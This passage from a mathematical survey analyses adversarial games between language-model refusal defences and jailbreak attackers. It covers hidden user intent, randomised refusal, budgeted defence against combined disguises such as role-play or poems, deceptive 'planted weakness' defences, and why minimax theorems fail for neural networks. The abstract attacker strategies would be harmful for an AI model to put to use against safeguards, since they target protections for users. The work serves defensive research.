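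For convergence, Deng and colleagues consider what happens when both players repeatedly switch to their best responses. They bound how strongly each player's best response reacts to a change in the other's policy. If the product of the two bounds is below 1, then two rounds of play bring any two starting points closer together by at least that factor. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. Banach's fixed point theorem then ensures that repeated play closes in on a single point from any start, and that the remaining distance shrinks geometrically. Since each player is giving a best response to the other at that point, it is the equilibrium. The product of the bounds is

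$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest probability with which the generator produces any text, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the normalising sum in the generator's best response. Deng and colleagues note that the product falls below 1 if $\beta$ is large enough.

They don't work out how large that is, but their conditions settle it. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ can be at most $1/N$, because the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, $\gamma$ can be at most $1/2$. And $\delta$ can be at most $(1-\gamma)^{-1/\beta}$, the value of the sum when the classifier is right about every text and as confident as the rules allow. Putting these together,

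$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}\ \ge\ \frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma}\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\beta}.$$

The proof therefore needs a penalty weight of more than eight times the number of possible texts. For texts of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this means a weight above $8\times10^{50}$. Deng and colleagues use 0.01 in their experiments, for which the product is at least $800N$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so best-response play may well converge for much smaller weights, but this proof doesn't show it. A weight as large as the proof requires would hold the generator almost exactly at its reference model, so the classifier would in effect be training on a fixed source of text, with hardly any adversary.

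## When the same prompt can come from a harmless or a harmful user

The prompt-by-prompt argument assumes that the loss depends only on the prompt and the response, but it can also depend on who is asking. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt a neighbour. The model receives only the text, so its best response depends on what fraction of the people who send that text are harmful. That fraction depends on which wordings attackers choose.

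Language models already use inferences about the user when they respond. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal representation of its user's intent from adversarial towards benign while leaving the harmful request unchanged. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. In deployment, a model has to infer intent largely from text that the attacker writes.

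### Why the prompts no longer separate

Suppose that a share $h$ of users is harmful. Harmless users write as they always have, and those who send prompt $x$ make up a share $b(x)$ of all traffic. Harmful users choose their wording and send $x$ with probability $q(x)$. The defender refuses $x$ with probability $r(x)$. Refusing a harmless user costs 1, and answering a harmful user who sent $x$ costs $v(x)$. The expected loss per user is

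$$L(r,q)\ =\ \sum_x b(x)\,r(x)\ +\ h\sum_x q(x)\,\big(1-r(x)\big)\,v(x).$$

Against a known attack, the defender should refuse $x$ when $h\,q(x)\,v(x)$ is larger than $b(x)$ and answer when it is smaller. This comparison depends on $q(x)$, so the defender can't fill in the row of its table for $x$ without knowing how often attackers use that wording. When attackers switch to a different wording, they change the best response to both the old wording and the new one. There may therefore be no single table that is the best reply to every attack, as there was without hidden intent.

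The game still has a saddle point. The loss is linear in the refusal probabilities $r$ when the attacker's probabilities $q$ are fixed, and linear in $q$ when $r$ is fixed. This remains true if the defender has more responses than "answer" and "refuse". Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies as before, and a tabular defender has a robust optimum that doesn't depend on who commits first. That optimum may require the defender to refuse at random.

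We can treat this game as zero-sum even though attackers presumably don't care how many harmless users the model refuses. The first sum in the formula doesn't contain $q$, so counting it as a gain for the attacker doesn't change which attack is best. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, use the same fact to turn a similar game into an equivalent zero-sum one. In their game, the sender is an attacker with a known probability and otherwise a normal user whose behaviour is fixed. They warn that the game would change significantly with two or more kinds of strategic attacker.

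### An example with two wordings

In this invented example, harmful users make up 30% of the traffic and can use either of two wordings. Harmless users who send wording 1 make up 20%, and those who send wording 2 make up 50%. Answering a harmful user incurs a loss of 1 if the request used wording 1 and 0.5 if it used wording 2, perhaps because wording 2 draws a vaguer answer. Refusing a harmless user also incurs a loss of 1.

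| Defender's rule | Loss from refusing harmless users | Loss from the best attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer both wordings | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Refuse wording 1 only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Refuse wording 2 only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Refuse both wordings | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Refuse wording 1 half the time | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The best deterministic rule is to answer everyone, which gives a loss of 0.30. Refusing wording 1 half the time reduces the loss to 0.25. Wording 1 then succeeds half the time and is worth 1 to the attacker when it does, while wording 2 always succeeds and is worth 0.5. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so attacks contribute $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ to the loss. Refusing one in seven harmless users adds the other 0.10.

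No defender can do better than 0.25, because an attacker who uses wording 1 two thirds of the time guarantees at least that loss. Harmful users who send wording 1 then make up $0.3\times\tfrac23=0.2$ of the traffic, the same share as harmless users who send it. Refusing wording 1 therefore prevents a loss of 0.2 from harmful users and adds a loss of 0.2 from harmless ones. Refusing wording 2 would prevent a loss of only 0.05 and add 0.5, so the defender should answer it. The defender then loses $0.2+0.05=0.25$ whether it refuses or answers wording 1.

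The game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. If the model answers everything, the attacker uses wording 1. The defender then prefers to refuse wording 1, so the attacker switches to wording 2, and the defender goes back to answering wording 1. If the attacker had to commit to a single wording, the defender's loss would be 0.20 for wording 1 and 0.15 for wording 2. The duality gap in deterministic strategies is therefore $0.30-0.20=0.10$.

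Refusing wording 1 half the time is optimal, but any refusal probability above 0 and below 0.75 for that wording gives a lower loss than always answering. If we multiply both harm values by $k$, the optimum stays at one half for every $k$ between $2/3$ and 4, because the ratio between the two wordings' values to the attacker is unchanged. The defender should answer everyone when $k$ is below $2/3$ and refuse everyone when it is above 4.

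Randomising helps here because attackers who avoid wording 1 have to settle for something worth less. If both wordings were worth 1 to them, refusing wording 1 half the time would only send them to wording 2, and the defender's loss would rise to $0.10+0.30=0.40$. To reduce the harm, the defender would have to refuse both wordings. Each percentage point of refusal would add 0.007 to the loss from refusing harmless users and remove only 0.003 of the loss from harm. The best rule would therefore be to answer everyone, with a loss of 0.30, and randomising would gain nothing. This version has a saddle point in deterministic strategies, in which the defender answers everything and the attacker always uses wording 2.

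Dritsoula and colleagues find the same pattern with any number of options, though their attacker keeps its reward when caught and pays a fixed penalty. These payoffs fit a malicious app that earns money before it is removed better than they fit a refused prompt. In most cases their game has no deterministic equilibrium. The defender can use only rules that flag every option whose reward to the attacker exceeds a threshold, with the threshold drawn at random. Options with higher rewards are then at least as likely to be flagged as those with lower rewards, if normal users sometimes choose every option. In the two-wording example, the defender likewise randomizes between "refuse wording 1" and "refuse nothing".

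Their attacker largely imitates normal users, but only among the most rewarding options. The formula for $L$ gives a version of this result for refusals. If the defender randomises on wording $x$, refusing and answering must be equally good, so $h\,q(x)\,v(x)=b(x)$ and

$$q(x)\ =\ \frac{b(x)}{h\,v(x)}.$$

Among the wordings on which the defender randomises, attackers favour the ones that many harmless users also send. Fewer attackers use a wording $x$ when its value $v(x)$ is higher, because fewer are then enough to make refusal worthwhile.

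The defender also can't treat the probability of harmful intent as a single fixed number. *Safety Game* (2025) models unknown intent as a chance event in which a response is scored for safety with probability $\beta/(\beta+1)$ and for helpfulness otherwise, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the model is. Setting $\beta=3/7$ would match the 30% of harmful users in the example. At equilibrium, however, half the users who send wording 1 are harmful, and one in six who send wording 2 are. These proportions depend on the attacker's strategy.

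### What it costs to rule out harm completely

La Malfa and colleagues want a defender that never completes a harmful conversation, whichever harmful goal the attacker has, which is a stricter requirement than a low expected loss. They call a prompt ambiguous if a real answer to it helps in one conversation and completes a harmful plan in another, while a refusal is useless in the first and prevents the harm in the second. A defender that sees only the current prompt must give a real answer with the same probability in both conversations, so it can't have any chance of helping the harmless user without also risking harm. In the two-wording example, ruling out harm means refusing both wordings, which gives a loss of 0.70.

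La Malfa and colleagues propose giving the defender memory, because what came before the ambiguous prompt may let it tell the two conversations apart. Their running record, called a watchman, tracks whether a real answer at this point could lead to harm even if the defender refuses everything afterwards. A fixed window of recent prompts isn't enough in general, because the revealing message may be older than the window. In the worst case, a watchman for $m$ relevant fragments needs $2^m$ different states, though storing one of them takes only $m$ bits.

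Even a perfect record of the conversation works only if harmless and harmful users' conversations differ somewhere. La Malfa and colleagues assume that whenever a harmless user needs an answer, no harmful user could exploit an answer given after the same history. This assumption fails if an attacker can copy a harmless conversation word for word and then misuse the answer. The defender then faces the two-wording game again, with whole conversations in place of wordings.

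### Two published arguments checked against the example

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which has a loss of 0. When intent is hidden, refusing everything has a positive loss, 0.70 in the example, so the comparison shows only that the equilibrium loss is at most 0.70. It doesn't show that every response is safe, and at equilibrium the defender answers half the attackers who use wording 1.

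The proof's comparison can't be made in their restricted game, where the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the example shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail there too. Harmless users send both wordings, so the defender must answer both. The attacker's best reply is to send wording 1. Because the defender has no other permitted rule, these strategies form an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which every harmful user gets a harmful answer.

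In Liu and colleagues' training, a judge decides from the prompt's text alone whether a request is harmful, so no prompt is labeled both harmless and harmful. This simplifies the game, but the same prompt can still come from a harmless or a harmful user. Suppose the judge labels wording 1 harmless. If it labels the answer harmful, the restricted defender has to give an unsafe response, contrary to the theorem. If it labels the answer harmless, the theorem can hold for the judge's scores while harmful users get what they want.

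Labelling wording 1 harmful would make the defender refuse it, and attackers would switch to wording 2. Each labelling of the two wordings leads to one of the four deterministic rules in the table, so the true loss is at least 0.30 even with the best labels.

Paulus and colleagues write the optimal defender as $\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)$, where $s$ is the original request, $c$ records whether it was harmful, and $x$ is the rewritten prompt. A defender that could see $c$ would refuse every harmful user in the example, answer every harmless one, and lose nothing. A deployed model sees only $x$ and loses 0.25. If the penalty for leaving the reference model has weight $\beta$, the best response of a defender that sees only $x$ is

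$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\bar\ell(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \bar\ell(x,y)\ =\ \sum_{c,s}P(c,s\mid x)\,\ell(c,s,x,y).$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c,s\mid x)$ is proportional to the frequency of the request times the probability that the attacker rewrites it as $x$, so the defender's formula depends on the attacker's policy. If the sets of texts are finite, an equilibrium still exists because each player's penalised reward is concave in that player's own probabilities. However, the argument that the equilibrium is unique no longer applies.

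Paulus and colleagues give the defender only the prompt during training, so it learns an average over the requests that could have produced that prompt. But one of their methods averages the wrong quantity. They assume that a judge comparing two responses prefers a refusal to an answer with probability $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the refusal's advantage in reward. Training fits the average of these probabilities, but minimising the expected loss requires the average of the advantages.

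Average loss and average preference probability can favour different responses when the stakes are unequal. Suppose refusing is better by 10 for a harmful user and worse by 1 for a harmless one. Refusal then has the lower expected loss when more than $1/11$ of senders, about 9%, are harmful. With only these two responses available, training on preferences moves the defender towards refusal only when the average of $\sigma(10)$ and $\sigma(-1)$, weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless senders, exceeds one half, which requires about 32% of senders to be harmful. Rare but serious harm gets too little weight because a preference probability can't exceed 1, however serious the harm is.

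### A defender with a limited budget

In the two-wording game, the defender is penalized for refusing because some users are harmless. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves harmless users out and gives the defender a limited budget instead. The budget represents training data, computing time and the usefulness lost through excessive caution, among other things. Without this limit, the defender could block everything without penalty.

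The attacker has an intent $i$, drawn with probability $p(i)$, and hides it with disguises such as role-play, metaphor or a poem. The attacker combines $k$ of $m$ disguises, which gives $N=\binom{m}{k}$ combinations. The defender divides a total effort of $c$, which is at most $N$, among all pairs of an intent $i$ and a combination $s$. In the simplest version, the probability of catching an attack equals the effort $r_{i,s}$ spent on its pair, up to 1. The attacker gains 1 if the attack gets through and 0 otherwise.

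A limit on refusing harmless users can also create such a budget. Suppose a developer caps the share of harmless users the model may refuse, and harmless traffic is spread evenly over the pairs. Each percentage point of refusal on any pair then uses up the same amount of the cap, just as effort uses up the budget.

For each intent, the attacker uses the combination with the least protection. The defender should therefore spread the effort for an intent evenly, since extra protection on one combination is wasted while another is weaker. Raising the protection of an intent by some amount costs $N$ times that amount, whichever intent it is, so the whole budget should go to the most likely one. The attacker's chance of success at equilibrium is

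$$J^*\ =\ 1-\frac{c}{N}\,\max_i p(i).$$

This is a saddle point if the attacker picks every combination with equal probability. A unit of effort on intent $i$ then blocks a share $p(i)/N$ of attacks wherever the defender puts it, so no division of the budget can block more than $c\max_i p(i)/N$. Always using the same combination is also a best response to the even defence, but the defender could then move its effort to that combination.

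Suppose there are ten disguises, a budget of 5, and three intents with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the attacker uses one disguise at a time, $N=10$ and it succeeds with probability $1-\tfrac{5}{10}\times0.5=0.75$. If it combines two disguises, $N=45$ and the probability rises to about 0.944. With the same budget, the defender now stops less than 6% of attacks, down from 25%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the defender fails completely as the number and complexity of the mixtures grow. This requires the pool of disguises to grow too. With a pool of ten, there are 252 ways to combine five disguises, the maximum, but only 10 ways to combine nine. Complicated disguises also make the answers harder to use, so the best number to combine is finite, as Wu and colleagues show in an extended version of the game. In the illustration, a second disguise no longer helps the attacker once it reduces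 the value of the answer by more than about 21%.

The formula corrects an earlier one. *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) had the defender divide its effort among intents in proportion to their probabilities, which makes the attacker's success $1-\tfrac{c}{N}\sum_i p(i)^2$, or 0.81 in the illustration. But if $g(i)$ is the share of the budget spent on intent $i$, the defender blocks a share of attacks proportional to $\sum_i p(i)g(i)$, which is largest when the whole budget goes to the most likely intent. The defender could therefore reduce the attacker's success from 0.81 to 0.75 by changing its strategy, so the earlier solution is an equilibrium only if all intents are equally likely. Wu and colleagues also simulated the 2026 game with 6 intents, 30 combinations and a budget of 10, and the defender's allocation settled on the pattern in the new formula. The simulation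 confirms the algebra but doesn't test the game's assumptions, because it relies on them.

Putting all the defender's effort on one intent lets attackers with the other two intents always succeed, and it is optimal only because the game fixes how common each intent is. If attackers could choose their intent, they would pick the unprotected ones, and the defender would have to spread its effort over all 30 pairs. The attacker would then succeed with probability $1-5/30$, about 0.83. Wu and colleagues obtain the same formula for the highest value that any distribution of intents can produce.

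The game also barely models hidden intent. The defender can set its protection separately for two intents in the same disguise, even if they lead to the same prompt. In the extended version, Wu and colleagues assume that the defender sees only a noisy signal of the intent, which becomes less informative as the attacker combines more disguises, but they don't use this assumption in any of the results they derive there.

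### Is misleading the attacker an equilibrium?

Wu and colleagues propose a defence that needs less effort. The defender could pretend to be weak against one disguise, for example by accepting harmful requests in that disguise and returning useless answers. An attacker who believed this would always use that disguise. The defender would then need only one unit of effort per intent, because it wouldn't have to protect against the others. If $c$ is a whole number, the attacker's success rate falls to 1 minus the total probability of the $c$ most likely intents. In the illustration, three units cover all three intents, and the success rate drops from 0.75 to zero.

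The outcome that Wu and colleagues call an equilibrium doesn't meet the standard definition for games with private information. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) gives that definition: all players know the rules and how likely each kind of private information is, and no player, whatever its private information, can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. In the illustration, the attacker can raise its payoff this way. The planted disguise never works, but the defender's other two units are too few to block the remaining nine disguises completely, so an attacker who switched to the least protected of those nine would sometimes succeed.

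A better false signal wouldn't help against an attacker who understands the game, because the attacker can ignore all signals and pick a disguise uniformly at random. This succeeds at least 75% of the time however the defender divides the budget, so no signal can bring the value of the game below 0.75. The theorem describes the defender's best allocation against an attacker who holds a particular false belief.

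Some real attackers may hold such beliefs, and then the idea has merit. Suppose the defender puts three units on the planted disguise, one for each intent, and spreads the other two over the remaining nine disguises for the most likely intent. Attackers who believe the signal always fail, and the others succeed with probability $1-0.5\times\tfrac29$, about 0.89. This beats the even defence if more than about 16% of attackers believe the signal.

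Wu and colleagues assigned the attacker to the disguises that each model already resisted best. Across four models, the share of attempts that got a useful answer past the filters fell by between 40% and 71%. This drop measures how much a deceived attacker would lose, but the experiments don't show how many attackers the deception would fool.

### When protection carries over between disguises

So far, work on one disguise has been useless against the others. Wu and colleagues allow it to carry over through a matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{t\to s}$ is the protection against combination $s$ that the defender gets from one unit of effort on combination $t$. The chance of catching an attack becomes

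$$a_{i,s}\ =\ \min\Big\{1,\ \sum_t T_{t\to s}\,r_{i,t}\Big\}.$$

The defender still wants to raise the weakest protection for each intent, but how much it can achieve now depends on $T$. This table gives the attacker's success in the illustration under three assumptions.

| Protection that carries over | One disguise, 10 choices | Two combined, 45 choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.944 |
| 10% to every other choice | 0.525 | 0.70 |
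| 100% from one particular choice to all others | 0 | 0 |

Even 10% carryover makes a large difference. With ten choices, spreading five units evenly protects each choice with probability $0.5\times(1+9\times0.1)=0.95$, compared with 0.5 when nothing carries over. More complicated disguises still help the attacker, but each choice gets a protection of at least $5\times0.1=0.5$ however many choices there are, so the attacker's success never rises above 0.75.

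Wu and colleagues want to exclude the case in the last row of the table, where a single defence covers everything. They limit the total protection that any combination would receive if one unit of effort went to each combination, including itself. This limit doesn't exclude that case. If one combination fully protects all the others, each of the others receives 1 from it and 1 from effort on itself. That total of 2 satisfies a limit of 2 however many combinations there are, yet one unit of effort per intent would stop every attack.

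The limit has to apply to what each combination gives. Suppose that a unit of effort on any combination produces a total protection of at most $G$, summed over all combinations. If the defender spends $R_i$ on intent $i$, the average protection over the $N$ combinations is at most $GR_i/N$, and the weakest can't exceed the average. Hence

$$J^*\ \ge\ 1-\frac{cG}{N}\,\max_i p(i),$$

so carrying over is worth at most a budget $G$ times as large. If $G$ stays fixed while the number of disguises grows, the attacker's success approaches 1. If $G$ grows in proportion to the number of disguises, as it roughly does when 10% carries over to every other choice, the defender can keep up.

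The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on how well a model that has learned to resist some disguises resists new ones. In the game, $T$ specifies how protection carries over, and protection from different sources is assumed to be additive, which keeps the defender's problem concave. In a neural network, protection carries over because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, but the effects need not be additive, and some may not help.

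## Why neural network weights break the convexity conditions

In practice, the defender is a neural network rather than a table, so $d$ stands for a setting of the network's weights. The objective $\min_d\max_a L(d,a)$ has the same form, but the standard proof that the order of play doesn't matter no longer applies.

### What Sion's theorem requires

Weights vary continuously, so the relevant result is Sion's generalisation of von Neumann's theorem. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 2. Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem*, gives a version that suits a defender who minimises. If the defender chooses from a set $D$ and the attacker from a set $A$, then

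$$\min_{d\in D}\,\sup_{a\in A} L(d,a)\ =\ \sup_{a\in A}\,\min_{d\in D} L(d,a)$$

under these conditions:

- **Convex sets.** A player who may choose either of two options may also choose any weighted average of them.
- **A compact set for the defender.** In finite dimensions, this means that $D$ is bounded and contains its boundary.
- **Quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity.** Against any fixed attack, an average of two defenders does no worse than the worse of the two. Against any fixed defender, an average of two attacks does at least as much damage as the weaker of the two.
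- **Semicontinuity.** The loss may jump, but only in one direction for each player. As defenders approach a limit, the loss at the limit can't be above the losses leading up to it (lower semicontinuity). As attacks approach a limit, the loss there can't be below them (upper semicontinuity).

The formula uses a supremum, or least upper bound, because a best attack may not exist. If $A$ is also compact, a best attack exists and the game has a saddle point.

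Sion gives an example in which the theorem fails because semicontinuity is violated at a single point. Both players choose a number from 0 to 1. The loss is 0 if the defender picks exactly 0 and the attacker's number is below ½, or if the defender picks exactly 1 and the attacker's number is at least ½. Otherwise the loss is 1. The defender can always get a loss of 0 by moving second, but if the defender moves first, the attacker can always force a loss of 1. Semicontinuity fails only where the defender picks 1 and the attacker picks ½. The loss there is 0, but upper semicontinuity in the attacker's choice requires it to be 1. If it were 1, the attacker could guarantee a loss of 1 by picking ½, and the order of play would no longer matter.

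### Averaging two working detectors

Quasi-convexity is the condition that neural networks violate most seriously. Consider a tiny network with two weights,

$$f(x)\ =\ \mathrm{relu}(w_1x)+\mathrm{relu}(w_2x),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that it serves as a harm detector. It reads one number $x$ from each prompt, which is $1$ or $-1$ for harmful prompts and $0$ for harmless ones, and it flags the prompt if the output exceeds ½.

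With weights $(1,-1)$ the output is $\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)=|x|$, so the detector gets every prompt right. Weights $(-1,1)$ swap the two terms, so the output is again $|x|$. The average of the two settings is $(0,0)$, which outputs zero everywhere and flags nothing. When an attacker sends $x=1$, the two original detectors each have a loss of 0, but the detector with the averaged weights has a loss of 1.

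Larger networks have the same problem, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer with $n$ units therefore has $n!$ orderings that give the same loss. If the loss were quasi-convex, the average of all these orderings would do at least as well as the original. But every unit in the averaged layer has the same weights, so the layer computes no more than a single unit could. The loss can be quasi-convex only if the extra units never help. The quasi-convexity condition may still hold between two nearby settings of the weights, but Sion's theorem requires it for every pair.

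### Unbounded weights and yes-or-no verdicts

The set of all possible weights is convex but unbounded, so the defender may have no best choice. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and refuses a harmful prompt with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its loss, the chance that it answers, is $1/(1+e^{\theta})$. The loss falls towards 0 as $\theta$ grows, but no finite $\theta$ makes it 0.

Language models behave in the same way, because their last step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability. Such a model therefore cannot meet *MAGIC*'s guarantee that the defender never samples an unsafe response, unless the developer excludes unlikely tokens from sampling. In practice, a missing optimum matters little if the model can get close to it. In the one-weight example, $\theta=10$ reduces the loss to 0.000045.

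Developers can make the set of networks compact by capping the size of the weights. Computers also store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so only finitely many networks are possible, and one of them must have the lowest worst-case loss. But a finite set of networks doesn't contain all the averages of its members, so it fails the convexity condition.

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make the loss jump. If the model samples its responses, the jumps average out because the expected loss multiplies each verdict by the probability of the response, and those probabilities change smoothly with the model's weights. The jumps remain if the model always gives its most likely response, or if a filter blocks every prompt whose score is above a threshold.

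For example, suppose a filter blocks prompts with scores above $t$. Harmless prompts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the filter blocks a share $1-t$ of them, and this share counts as loss. One harmful prompt has a score of 0.6 and adds a loss of 1 if it gets through. Just below $t=0.6$, the total loss is just above 0.4, but at $t=0.6$ the harmful prompt gets through and the loss jumps to 1.4. No threshold achieves a loss of exactly 0.4. If the filter also blocked scores equal to $t$, then $t=0.6$ would achieve it.

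The treatment of ties can favour one player. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) count a classifier's ties as errors. This makes the loss upper semicontinuous in the input, which is the property the attacker needs. They find that the attacker always has an optimal strategy, while the defender may have none, even if it can randomise over classifiers.

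### Prompts have no average

The attacker's set fails the first condition because there is no prompt halfway between two prompts. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the attacker choose embeddings, the vectors that a network converts tokens into. Embeddings can be averaged, but the loss isn't necessarily quasi-concave in them. The model may respond safely to the point halfway between two successful jailbreaks, which may not correspond to any text.

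In *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) study a continuous attacker of this kind, which perturbs an agent's observation of its environment. They limit the size of the perturbation, so the set of allowed perturbations is convex and compact. They say the perturbation represents a shock, such as a spike in other agents' demand, not an adversarial text prompt. The loss still isn't concave in the perturbation, because the perturbation passes through a neural network. They limit the network's sensitivity along the attacker's search path, which keeps the search stable, but the search can still stop at a local maximum instead of the strongest attack.

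Letting the attacker choose prompts at random is a neater solution, because probability distributions over a finite set of prompts form a convex and compact set, and the expected loss is linear in the attacker's probabilities. Randomising doesn't help an attacker who moves second, but it can raise the loss that an attacker who moves first can guarantee, which narrows the gap between the two orders of play. It closes the gap if the loss is convex in the defender's choice, but quasi-convexity isn't enough, as the next example shows.

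### Two prompts that share a weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and refuses a harmful prompt with probability $\sigma(w)$ and a harmless one with probability $\sigma(2w)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. As in the training game of Liu and colleagues, the attacker can also win by getting the model to refuse a harmless prompt, so the loss is $1-\sigma(w)$ on the harmful prompt and $\sigma(2w)$ on the harmless one.

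A tabular defender would refuse the harmful prompt, answer the harmless one, and have zero loss. This model can't do that, because increasing $w$ makes it refuse both prompts more often. Its worst-case loss is lowest at $w=0$, where it refuses each prompt half the time and the loss is 0.5. If the attacker committed to one prompt, the model's loss could be made arbitrarily close to 0 by making $w$ very large for the harmful prompt or very negative for the harmless one.

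If the attacker may randomise, its best strategy is to send the harmful prompt about 54.7% of the time. The model's expected loss is then

$$0.547\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)+0.453\,\sigma(2w),$$

which is never below about 0.453. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.047 but doesn't close. On each prompt separately, the loss only rises or only falls as $w$ increases, so it is quasi-convex. The weighted sum isn't: it is about 0.453 at $w=-0.9$, rises to 0.5 at $w=0$, and comes back down towards 0.453 for very large $w$. Averages of convex functions are always convex, but averages of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. Allowing random prompts therefore fixed the attacker's side of the theorem and broke the defender's.

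The convexity conditions also fail if we describe the model by its response probabilities instead of its weight. The expected loss is linear in these probabilities, as it was for tabular policies, but the available policies no longer form a convex set. With $w=0$, the model refuses both prompts with probability 0.50. With $w=2$, it refuses the harmful prompt with probability 0.88 and the harmless one with probability 0.98. Averaging the two policies gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.74. But any $w$ that gives 0.69 on the harmful prompt gives 0.83 on the harmless one, so no value of $w$ produces the average.

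Sion's theorem needs a convex set and a suitably shaped loss under the same choice of variables. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, describe a general difficulty in meeting both conditions with neural networks. The set of weights is convex, but the loss is not convex in the weights. In many games the loss is convex in the functions that the networks compute, but the set of those functions is not convex.

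### Why a robust optimum still exists

A robust optimum requires much less than a saddle point. It exists whenever the defender's set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the defender's choice for every attack. To prove this, let $W(d)=\sup_a L(d,a)$ be the worst-case loss of defender $d$. For any number $c$,

$$\{d: W(d)\le c\}\ =\ \bigcap_{a}\ \{d: L(d,a)\le c\},$$

because the worst case is at most $c$ exactly when every attack causes a loss of at most $c$. Lower semicontinuity makes each set on the right closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary, and an intersection of closed sets is closed.

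Let $v$ be the greatest lower bound of $W$, and let $D_n$ be the set of defenders with a worst-case loss of at most $v+1/n$. Each $D_n$ is closed and nonempty, and contains $D_{n+1}$. In a compact set, such a nested sequence always has a point in common. That common defender has a worst-case loss of at most $v+1/n$ for every $n$, so its worst-case loss is $v$ and it is a robust optimum.

The proof requires neither convexity nor any assumption about the attacker's set, so it covers discrete prompts. A language model that has capped weights and samples its responses meets both conditions, so some setting of its weights has the lowest possible worst-case loss, though the proof doesn't show how to find it.

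A game that fails Sion's conditions can still have a saddle point, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, in a game that scores only harm, a network that refuses every prompt is part of a saddle point, whatever the shape of the loss elsewhere. In the one-weight model, the gap appeared because the model also had to answer a harmless prompt.

### Two games on an interval

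Whether a missing saddle point hurts the defender depends on which player needs to randomise. In two simple games, the defender picks a setting $t$ and the attacker picks an attack $a$, both between −1 and 1.

Let the loss in the first game be $(t-a)^2$, so attacks work best when $a$ is far from the defender's setting $t$. If the defender commits first, the attacker chooses the endpoint farther from $t$ and causes a loss of $(1+|t|)^2$. The robust optimum is $t=0$, with a worst-case loss of 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender sets $t=a$ and the loss is 0. The gap between these two values is 1, so the game has no saddle point in pure strategies.

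Here the loss has the right shape for the defender but the wrong shape for the attacker: attacks at −1 and 1 each cause a loss of 1 against $t=0$, while their average causes none. Suppose that the attacker instead chooses between −1 and 1 by tossing a fair coin. The expected loss is then

$$\tfrac12(t-1)^2+\tfrac12(t+1)^2\ =\ t^2+1,$$

which is at least 1 for every $t$. The setting $t=0$ and the coin toss form a saddle point with a value of 1. The defender had the right setting all along, and no random defence could improve on it. Someone who saw only the gap of 1 might wrongly conclude that the defender should randomise.

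In the second game, the loss is $1-(t-a)^2/4$, which is highest when the attack $a$ matches the defender's setting $t$. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks $a=t$ and causes a loss of 1, the highest possible. This is true for every $t$, so every setting is a robust optimum. If the attacker commits first, the defender moves to the end of the range farther from $a$, so the attacker does best by choosing $a=0$, which gives a loss of ¾.

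If the defender tosses a fair coin between −1 and 1, its expected loss is

$$1-\tfrac18(a+1)^2-\tfrac18(a-1)^2\ =\ \tfrac34-\tfrac{a^2}{4}.$$

This is at most ¾, so the coin toss cuts the worst-case loss from 1 to ¾. The coin toss and the attack $a=0$ form a saddle point. Averaging the two settings instead of choosing between them at random gives $t=0$, against which the attack $a=0$ causes a loss of 1.

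In the sine game of Jin and colleagues, where the loss is $\sin(t+a)$, both players need to randomise. A player who chooses between 0 and $\pi$ with a coin toss makes the expected loss 0 whatever the other player does.

| Loss | Defender commits first, pure strategies | Attacker commits first, pure strategies | Value with mixed strategies | Who needs to randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(t-a)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | Attacker |
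| $1-(t-a)^2/4$ | 1 | ¾ | ¾ | Defender |
| $\sin(t+a)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | Both |

A company that deploys a single model incurs the loss in the first numerical column. It could reduce that loss by randomising in the second and third games, but not in the first. The first game is an example of a general rule that one fixed defender does as well as any random mixture if the defender's set is convex and compact and the loss is convex and lower semicontinuous in the defender's choice. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, which is the main reason to consider choosing among trained models at random.

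### Games with hidden convexity

Some researchers have tried to recover the guarantees by using the convexity that remains in the networks' outputs. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, study games of the form

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ L\big(F(\theta),G(\phi)\big).$$

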